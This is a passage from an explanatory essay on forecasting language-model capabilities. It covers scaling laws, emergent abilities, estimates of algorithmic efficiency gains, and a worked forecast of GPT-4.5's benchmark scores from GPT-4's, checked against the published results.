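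Some tasks are impossible for a small network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, can solve only if it has enough layers. Changing the metric cannot remove such a limit. The limit may matter less for models that write out their reasoning, since they can divide the work between many passes through the network.

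*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. This is weak evidence about models the size of GPT-4, because the models studied were small and a change in vocabulary is not the same as a new ability. A recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), says that researchers still dispute whether new abilities appear suddenly.

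The reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo helps forecasters only if someone has measured a smoothly changing quantity in the smaller models and knows how it translates into the score that users care about. Ruan and colleagues (2024) made some progress using about 100 publicly available models. They described each model by a few general measures of ability, and found that several supposedly emergent abilities then followed S-curves that they could predict from weaker models.

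### GPT-4's coding score and a trend that reversed

OpenAI used a smooth quantity of this kind to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. It defined the pass rate as the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, and fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−(average of ln pass rate) = α × *C*^(−*k*)

*C* is training compute, and α and *k* are positive constants. For example, a model with 1/100,000 of GPT-4's compute might have a typical pass rate of 1.8%, and one with 1/1,000 might have 13.5%. The left-hand side of the formula is then 4 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger, so it halves with each 100-fold increase in compute. Another 1,000-fold increase, to GPT-4's compute, reduces it to 0.71, which corresponds to a pass rate of 49%. A straight line through the two pass rates, plotted against the logarithm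 of compute, would give only 31%.

OpenAI recorded its predictions before it finished training GPT-4. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. As with the loss, outsiders learned of the predictions only after the result.

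The method also requires problems that small models already solve occasionally. OpenAI restricted its fit to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts, because it could not reliably measure very low pass rates. So this success is weak evidence that OpenAI could have predicted GPT-4's performance on the 15 hardest problems, which are closer to what people mean by a new ability.

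Extending the trend from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction on another task, Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model has to judge whether a decision, such as accepting a bet, was sensible given what the person knew, even if it turned out badly. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better than they had. OpenAI does not report having made a prediction for this task.

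One plausible explanation is that medium-sized models learned to judge decisions by their outcomes, and only GPT-4 learned to ignore the outcome when it was irrelevant. If so, the earlier models were improving at a simpler skill that gave wrong answers on this test. A forecaster could not have predicted the reversal from the scores alone, and would have needed to examine why the models answered incorrectly.

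### How accurate the forecasts have been

In 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried to predict performance on many benchmarks at once in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. GPT-3's developers had tested eight models of different sizes on benchmarks in 11 categories, including translation, reading and arithmetic. Finnveden rescaled the results so that guessing scored zero and his estimate of the best possible performance scored one. He plotted these scores against each model's loss, fitted straight lines and S-curves, and used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute each level of performance would require.

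Most categories improved at similar rates. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and a language test whose questions people had written to fool AI models. Arithmetic and unscrambling showed no progress at first and then improved very quickly. Finnveden thought this was because they are narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick. He thought nearly perfect scores across the categories would take at least 1,000 times more compute, and he would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times more had been enough.

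A little over a year later, Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* compared his S-curves with Google's new model. PaLM's average was almost exactly on the trend, though it was above the curve for some categories and below it for others. Finnveden did not regard this as a clear success, because the average depended on how he had weighted the categories and because improvements in training methods in the two years since GPT-3 should have put PaLM above the trend.

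In 2023, Finnveden added GPT-4 to his comparison. It used about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI had published scores for only four of his original benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than expected on one, worse on two and about as expected on the fourth, so its average was again on the trend. But by then he had replaced Kaplan's scaling laws with Chinchilla's, which predict faster progress for the same compute. The 2023 comparison therefore supports his general method but does not test his 2020 forecast.

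Averages are easier to predict than single tests because the errors partly cancel. David Owen (2024) estimated the difference using eleven families of language models. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, were off by about 6 percentage points. For individual tasks the typical error was 18 points, which is larger than the first gain on the hard test in the S-curve example. The three tests in that example show the same effect, since their average rises by about 16 points at each step while the single scores rise by anything from 1 to 32.

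Some tests follow no usable trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how test scores change with scale and found predictable trends in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A forecaster who has seen only the published successes, such as OpenAI's chart for HumanEval, will expect too much from the method.

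How far a prediction extrapolates also matters. In their 2025 study of mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues used Pythia, a family of eight openly available models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems, many times each. The researchers then hid the largest model's GSM8K results and tried to predict them from the smaller models' results.

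Once the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, the error fell to about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 10%, that means a forecast between 8% and 13%. Forecasts were unreliable when the fit used only smaller models. OpenAI's HumanEval prediction covered a factor of 1,000 in compute, but OpenAI could choose its problems and train its own models for the purpose. The Pythia target had only about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the factor of 100 may not hold for much larger models.

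Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted success from the probability that a model assigned to a correct worked solution. The constants in this formula were much more stable, and hardly changed when the fit used models trained with up to about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The predictions were about as accurate as before. A forecaster using this method would also have to predict the probability that the future model will assign to the worked solutions.

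These studies concern base models or models from a single developer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead looked at thousands of publicly downloadable models, most of them post-trained. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve of score against pretraining compute, placed so that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the curve is at 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 83% on an instruction-following test.

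To see whether the curves stayed valid, the team divided the models into four periods up to March 2025 and compared each curve with the models of the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the 98% target. The main exception was MATH, where new models beat the old curve more often than intended.

This result is weaker than it seems. Even a curve drawn far too high would miss the 98% target by only 2 points, because no more than 100% of models can be below it. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that penalises curves that are too high. By that measure, the error across all six benchmarks was only about 21% lower than for a flat line that ignored compute. They also compared models only within the range of compute that the two periods shared. The test therefore shows that the relationship between compute and scores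 was fairly stable over time, but not that it can predict the scores of a model larger than any in the data.

Mathematics scores can rise a great deal without a larger model. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% among the earliest models to 94% among the latest, a gain of 6.2 in log-odds. At the rate used above, 1.5 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, that gain is equivalent to about four tenfold increases. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH does, the attainable score rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

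Post-training may account for some of this difference. Base models scored close to the best post-trained models with similar compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below them in mathematics and instruction following. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models with more compute quite often scored lower than those with less, while the best scores after post-training rose more consistently. A forecast based on pretraining compute is therefore more reliable for knowledge than for mathematics, unless the forecaster also knows how the developer will post-train the model.

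### Is the loss the wrong thing to predict?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that people misunderstand what scaling laws predict. The laws show that larger models get better at predicting the next word, but users care little about that. They want new abilities, and no law predicts that these will keep appearing. If models can only learn tasks represented in their training data, more data eventually stops helping because it contains no new kinds of task.

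They also argued that a trend can end without warning. Aircraft stopped getting faster in the 1970s and processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s, largely because further increases were no longer worth the cost. In their view, language models might be able to scale by another factor of 100 or so, or might already have reached the end. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, returned to the subject after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models.

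Prediction error, or loss, now seems to matter more to users than has been claimed. In the Pythia study, the probability that models assigned to a correct worked solution, which is closely related to the loss, predicted how often they solved the problem. Du and colleagues found that exam scores began to rise at a particular loss. The loss on text that resembles a specific task is often a good guide to performance on that task, though the average loss on general text can be a poor one.

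Their warning about new abilities has held up better. Most of the successful forecasts are for existing tests on which the smaller models already had some success. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that it was not clear in advance which skills would appear at which loss. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new abilities would be predictable if researchers could find measures that change smoothly, but they think this is hard, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

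Later results do not support the suggestion that progress might already have ended. The losses of OpenAI's models continued to fall, and the attainable scores in Zhang and colleagues' data kept rising. But the large gains in mathematics at a fixed model size cannot have come from making models bigger, so they are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's main conclusion that scaling alone would not lead to artificial general intelligence. Anyone who cites those gains as evidence for a spending forecast is attributing other improvements to compute.

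### Tasks with some success and tasks with none

A forecaster has much more evidence about what a larger model will do if the current model already completes the task occasionally. If the success rate rose from 0.5% in the previous model to 2% in this one, the forecaster can see a trend, even if the model is still useless for that task. This isn't possible when the score is zero. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than guessing, and those scores didn't show which tasks a larger model would learn first.

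A model that scores zero may also have a small but real chance of success. If it fails all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds of success, a model with a 3% success rate would reach 12%, while one with a rate of 0.1% would reach only 0.4%. The forecaster can tell these cases apart by running more attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, although running that many is practical only if a computer can check the answers. This method doesn't work on a multiple-choice test, because a lucky guess looks the same as a real solution.

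A forecaster may be able to test the steps of a longer job separately. Suppose a job has ten steps and the current model succeeds at each of them 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole job only 0.6% of the time, and a test of 100 such jobs would probably show no successes or one. If ten times the compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds of success at every step, the model succeeds at each step 87% of the time and completes about 25% of the jobs. A forecaster could have anticipated this rise from the scores for the steps but not from the scores for the whole job.

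The calculation assumes that the model has some chance of success at every step. If it cannot do one of the ten steps at all, it will complete none of the jobs, however good it becomes at the other nine. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which they rarely are in practice, since a model may notice and correct an earlier mistake, or one mistake may ruin everything that follows.

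## Allowing for more efficient training methods

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, so a forecast that only scales up the hardware leaves out part of the progress. Effective compute accounts for both parts by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses ten times the compute and its methods have become nine times as efficient, effective compute rises 90-fold. The new model should then perform like one trained by the old methods with 90 times the compute.

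A forecaster can use effective compute instead of training compute in a scaling law. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, multiplying compute by 10 removes 34% of the reducible loss, and multiplying effective compute by 90 removes 55%.

The efficiency rate also converts a rise in compute into time. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, better methods alone take this long to match a tenfold rise in compute:

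months = 12 × ln 10 / ln *g*

Ege Erdil's 2025 essay for Epoch AI used this conversion to predict how much models would improve that year. At his assumed rate, a tenfold rise in compute was worth 17 months of better methods. He added ten months for the better methods that would arrive before the end of the year, so he expected a larger improvement in 2025 than in the two years since GPT-4.

The answer depends heavily on *g*. The last column of the table shows the rise in effective compute for a model that uses ten times its predecessor's compute and comes out two years later.

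| Efficiency gain per year | Time to match 10x compute | Rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 40 months | 40x |
| 3x | 25 months | 90x |
| 5.3x (doubling every five months) | 17 months | 280x |
| 6x | 15 months | 360x |
| 10x | 12 months | 1,000x |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, effective compute grew roughly 300-fold to 1,000-fold per generation. A GPT-4.5 with ten times GPT-4's physical compute therefore looks well short of a full generation ahead if training efficiency triples each year, but a full generation ahead if efficiency grows 6x or 10x a year.

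### How researchers estimate the rate

Nobody can observe efficiency directly, so most researchers infer it from models' training compute, performance and release dates. The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach it falls over time.

Estimating efficiency gains from successive models can give absurd results when the models come from different companies. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training would become about 244 million times more efficient in a year. It is more likely that OpenAI already had more efficient methods than xAI when Grok 4 came out.

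*Algorithmic progress in language models* instead adds time to the Chinchilla formula. It replaces the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D* with effective quantities that grow with the year *Y*:

*N*(effective) = *N* × e^(μ(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*D*(effective) = *D* × e^(ν(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y*₀ is the reference year, and the researchers choose μ and ν to fit the losses of past models. For 2012–2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by about 3x a year. After an update to the data, Epoch AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 64x.

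The fit assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction, and that progress might have been up to nine times slower. The assumption is certainly wrong, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. Erdil used such differences to explain why xAI's Grok 3 was only somewhat better than rivals with a tenth of its compute. Grok 3 was much better than xAI's own Grok 2, which used 10 to 15 times less compute.

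To separate compute from methods, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began with models that share a recipe. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one score per model, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed:

score = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families each contain four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so comparing models within a family isolates the effect of compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

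That result rests on 12 models. Llama 2 alone gives a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4x, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. A smaller *k* means that compute explains less of the past improvement and methods explain more. The full range of rates is 1x to 50x. Following the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raised the central estimate to 9x.

Their scores also include some gains from post-training, such as reasoning training, which the older 3x figure leaves out. This may explain part of the difference between 3x and 6x, but the ranges are wide enough that the two results do not conflict.

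### Catching up is easier than leading

The highest estimates, unlike the others, measure how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the reduction at 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The paper is by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI.

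For each successive score level on a benchmark index from the company Artificial Analysis, the calculation fits a line through the record-low compute. The median slope is 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60x. Slopes for individual levels range from 2x to 30,000x. A commenter suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high figures. Without them, the median stays at 16x and the weighted average falls to 44x. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI expects about 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

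A developer that is catching up can train its model on the output of a better one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model while using only 3% of its training compute. But DistilBERT depended on BERT, and a company building the most capable model has no better model to copy, so a forecaster should not apply the 16x or 60x figures to it.

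Followers also know that the goal is achievable, and sometimes how the leader achieved it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 40x a year. However, the newer model had the advantage of reasoning at length before answering, which uses extra compute per question that the training figures don't include.

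### Better data or better models?

DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2. If efficiency grew 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's training methods would be almost a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two networks are fairly similar. Ho thinks much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models from scratch. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Using the newest data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and using the newest recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Changing both together helped as much as using about 15 times the compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, which is less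 than the 44 times they would get by multiplying the separate gains.

This is far below 3x a year. One reason may be the small scale of their experiments, since GPT-4 used two million times as much compute as their largest runs. They tested the models on fairly easy questions and did not study synthetic data. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text too. If so, a forecaster who applied their 12x for data to a much larger model would overestimate the gain.

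| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 1.5x–64x | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1x–50x | The most capable models |
| MIRI | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (for its overall forecast) | Catching up, 2023–2025 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 1.49x–1.65x (one standard deviation) | Small models, 2019–2025 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's own guess) | 10x | 2x–50x (80% interval) | All training, including post-training |

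Agreement between such estimates can also mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at three well-known figures of 3x to 4x a year, including a guess of 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two of them concern training, but the third is for the falling cost of running a model.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

All the calculations so far assume that the efficiency multiplier is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, present evidence against this. They asked which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 3x-a-year study implied for 2012–2023.

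First they replaced modern features of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features made little difference. A newer activation function, the operation that transforms signals inside the network, made training 17% more efficient, and a better way of representing word order made it 44% more efficient. The gains also overlapped. The separate effects of four features implied a combined gain of about 3.5x, but when the team reversed all four at once, the measured gain was only 1.33x. Even after including generous published figures for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total gain at this scale was under 100x.

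Then they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. They trained both types at many sizes and fitted a power law to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's loss therefore falls faster as compute grows, and an LSTM needs an increasingly large multiple of the transformer's compute to match it.

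| Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM would need |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 times as much |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26 times as much |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | about 3,400 times as much |

With these exponents, the advantage grows in proportion to *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or *C*^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

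The other innovation whose benefit grew with scale was the change from Kaplan's way of dividing compute between model size and training text to Chinchilla's. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for the compute frontier in 2023, the original transformer raised training efficiency 352x, Chinchilla's division 3.7x and everything else 2.6x. Together they raised it about 3,400x, or 2.1x a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla's division account for 88% of the total gain.

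### Counting the same progress twice

Suppose a developer trains larger transformers every year and never changes its methods. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would seem to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The apparent growth comes entirely from training the same architecture with more compute.

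A scaling law for transformers already includes this benefit, because researchers fitted it to transformers. A forecaster who puts a larger compute budget into that law and then adds 63% a year for better methods counts the benefit twice.

If compute stopped growing, a forecaster who treated the 2.1x annual rate as independent of compute would expect a 41-fold efficiency gain over the next five years. The actual gain might be only about fourfold. Gundlach's team estimates that at a constant 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the inventions from 2012 to 2023 improved efficiency only about 20x, or 1.3x a year. New methods might also become harder to find, since researchers could not see the benefit of an idea that only works in very large runs.

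Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better methods help only if there is enough training compute to use them. With compute fixed at 100 units, capability would rise until efficiency also reached 100 and then stop. They consider Gundlach's results conclusive evidence against a simple product of compute and efficiency. They also suggest that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed supply of compute, researchers might look for better ways to train small models, as some universities already do, and efficiency gains would slow less than the past pattern implies.

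### How strong is the evidence?

The experiments are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while holding the fitted losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP constant, gives a total between 485x and 35,860x. Even the extrapolated figure is for a run about 1,500 times smaller than GPT-4's, because the team defined the frontier by a trend through many notable models.

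The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Earlier studies disagree about whether the type of network changes the exponent. One on speech found a steeper curve for transformers, while one on translation found little difference.

There is also evidence of progress without more compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute, and Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that efficiency grew 2x to 5x a year. Both models are transformers, so the LSTM result cannot explain the improvement. Better data might explain it, and so might training on the output of larger models.

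The two main innovations, the transformer (2017) and Chinchilla's rule (2022), predate GPT-4, so its successor could not gain much by adopting either. Apart from these, Gundlach's team found almost no change in the exponent, which was 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. An average rate of efficiency improvement that includes the switch from LSTMs could therefore be too high for the next model, unless developers find something comparable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats the finding as a weak reason to doubt extrapolations of past efficiency trends.

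### What to state with an efficiency rate

The estimated gain from new methods also depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. If the target had been easier, the old methods could have reached it with a little more compute, and the gain from new methods would look smaller. With a harder target, the old methods might need an enormous amount of compute, so new methods would seem to explain almost all the progress.

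An efficiency rate should therefore be stated with a reference model, a scale of compute and a level of performance. "Efficiency triples every year" includes none of these. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes all three in a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025, using an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper forecast that a year later the most efficient model to score 65 would need about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much.

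## Worked example: predicting GPT-4.5 from GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so we can make the forecast that was possible a month earlier and compare it with what happened. This is an unusually good test case because the same company trained both models, used the extra compute mainly for pretraining, and has since published a chart showing both models' losses.

### The forecast in January 2025

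The half-number rule gives ten times GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nearly two years passed between the two releases. At the usual estimate of 3x a year, training methods would have become about eight times as efficient in that time, so effective compute would have risen about 80-fold. A full GPT generation had raised effective compute 300-fold to 1,000-fold, so on a logarithmic scale the forecaster should have expected about two-thirds to three-quarters of a generation.

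Ten times the compute also removes about a third of the reducible loss, or 2% of the total loss. Outsiders could not use this to make predictions for OpenAI's models because OpenAI kept their losses secret. But test scores were public, and the increase in compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had also been about tenfold. On the six tests from OpenAI's technical report, that step raised the log-odds of a correct answer by an average of 1.2, with a range of 0.5 to 2.2.

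We can apply these gains to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 35.7% on it. Adding 1.2 to the log-odds of that score gives a forecast of 65% for GPT-4.5, and the range of gains gives 48% to 83%.

The forecaster would also have read The Information's November 2024 report that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat earlier models at coding. Bloomberg soon reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Orion became GPT-4.5, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4.5: "Not a frontier model"?* (2025).

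The scaling laws predicted a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to Orion than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because GPT-4 used about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, while Orion used about ten times as much as GPT-4. The report about coding was more informative, since a tenfold increase in compute should have visibly improved coding.

Ege Erdil's essay for Epoch AI was much more optimistic. It dates from around the end of February 2025, since Erdil wrote it after xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February and counted ten months to the end of the year. He names Grok 3 as the only model of the new generation so far and uses no results from GPT-4.5.

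Erdil expected the new models to use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each and to bring a performance jump at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He expected OpenAI's next base model to improve on GPT-4o, which succeeded GPT-4 in May 2024, by about as much as Grok 3 had improved on xAI's Grok 2.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 (2025) describes it as the company's largest and most knowledgeable model yet. OpenAI scaled up pretraining and then used post-training methods similar to GPT-4o's, without the reasoning training it used for o1 and o3-mini. The first version of the card stated that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but OpenAI removed this line in an update.

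OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's training compute. The best available figure is Karpathy's, ten times that of GPT-4, and Interconnects suggests the increase might come from five times as many parameters and twice as much training data. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* (2025) also gives a possible tenfold increase, but infers it from OpenAI's remark that each new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities, so the figure is not an independent measurement.

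The table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and the reasoning models of the time. The first three rows are from OpenAI's launch announcement. The other two, both reported by Willison, are OpenAI's SimpleQA result and the Aider score from Paul Gauthier, who maintains that benchmark.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% (o3-mini) |
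| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% (o3-mini) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% (o3-mini) |
| SimpleQA, false answers (lower is better) | 61.8% | 37.1% | 44% (o1) |
| Aider polyglot (programming in several languages) | 23.1% | 45% | 60.4% (o3-mini) |

GPT-4.5's GPQA score of 71.4% was a little above the central forecast of 65% and well inside the forecast range. GPQA has four options per question, and correcting for lucky guesses lowers the forecast to about 52%, with a range of 41% to 70%. GPT-4.5 scored slightly above that range.

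One test is weak evidence, but the other scores support a similar conclusion. Across the five tests, GPT-4.5's log-odds were on average about 1.0 higher than GPT-4o's, which is almost as large as GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5, though on different tests. The gains ranged from 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified to 1.7 on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. The small gain on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with the earlier report about coding.

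OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times GPT-4o's price for input and 15 times for output. The model was also slow, taking 112 seconds to answer when Willison asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. OpenAI told developers that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that the company might stop offering them the model.

### How people received it

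OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that GPT-4.5 would not "crush benchmarks", but many people were still disappointed, as the title of The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* suggests. That article interprets the model as an attempt to build a better foundation for later reasoning training. Interconnects had expected the larger scale to have obvious effects and admitted that it did not.

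Karpathy had early access to GPT-4.5 and found everything a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. He remembered the same difficulty two years earlier, at a hackathon to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but convincing ones were hard to find. This matters for the forecast because people who called GPT-4.5 a letdown were comparing it with a GPT-4 they remembered as an obvious leap.

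Karpathy then published answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts and let people vote without knowing which model had written each answer. GPT-4o won on four of the five prompts. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people had preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time, depending on the type of question.

The two results are less inconsistent than they look. If voters preferred GPT-4.5 on 60% of suitable prompts, it would still lose at least four of five rounds about 9% of the time. If the models were equally good, it would lose that many about 19% of the time. Thousands of voters would not reduce this uncertainty much, because they would all judge the same five pairs of answers. Karpathy also chose the prompts himself, the voters were his online followers, and the poll tested writing rather than factual accuracy, the area where GPT-4.5 had improved most clearly.

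The poll may also be a poor test of the effect of scale because, according to Interconnects, OpenAI probably trained the current version of GPT-4o partly on GPT-4.5's output. If so, the poll compared a large model with a smaller one that had already learned from it and that OpenAI had been able to refine more quickly.

### How well Erdil's forecasts did

Erdil's forecast covered the whole industry up to the end of 2025, so GPT-4.5 tests only part of it. He also predicted prices and gave median forecasts for the best scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

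| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| About 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a typical new model | About 2 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 |
| Prices 2–3 times as high at first | 15–30 times GPT-4o's for GPT-4.5 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | About 81% |
| 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | No more than about 52% |

The compute forecast was good for GPT-4.5 but not for every later model, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Erdil was wrong about the price by roughly a factor of ten. He expected the new models to have about ten times as many parameters as GPT-4o, and OpenAI charged more than ten times as much for a model that may have been about that size. GPT-4.5 cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-4 did at launch ($30 for input and $60 for output), which is within Erdil's range, so a forecaster using GPT-4 as the baseline would have got the price right.

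Both of his benchmark forecasts were too high. The 81% on SWE-bench Verified is Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The model failed on 19% of the problems, nearly twice the 10% that Erdil's forecast implied. The best score on FrontierMath's first three tiers in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) was 52.4%. That was published almost four months after Erdil's deadline, so the year-end score was probably lower.

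Erdil correctly expected a great deal of progress in mathematics and programming. He reasoned that models would soon solve tasks on which they already showed some competence, which led him to overestimate how fast they would solve the last difficult problems on each test. He also expected the new models to use perhaps 100 times as much compute for reasoning training, so his benchmark forecasts were not only about larger base models.

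Some of his other predictions are harder to grade. He thought that by the end of 2025 AI agents would be able to reliably book a restaurant through a website or reconstruct ten years of chess-engine ratings from archived web pages. They would still be unable, he thought, to finish most video games or fix an unfamiliar problem on someone's computer. These tasks are specific enough to test, but the grade could depend on whether "reliably" means 80% of the time or 99%.

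He forecast a jump at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This was nearly right for GPT-4.5 when compared with GPT-4o, the baseline he used. The average gain was 1.0 in log-odds, against 1.2 for the earlier jump. On GPQA, the forecast was right if we use GPT-4 as the baseline, which gives a gain of 1.5.

### The losses OpenAI published

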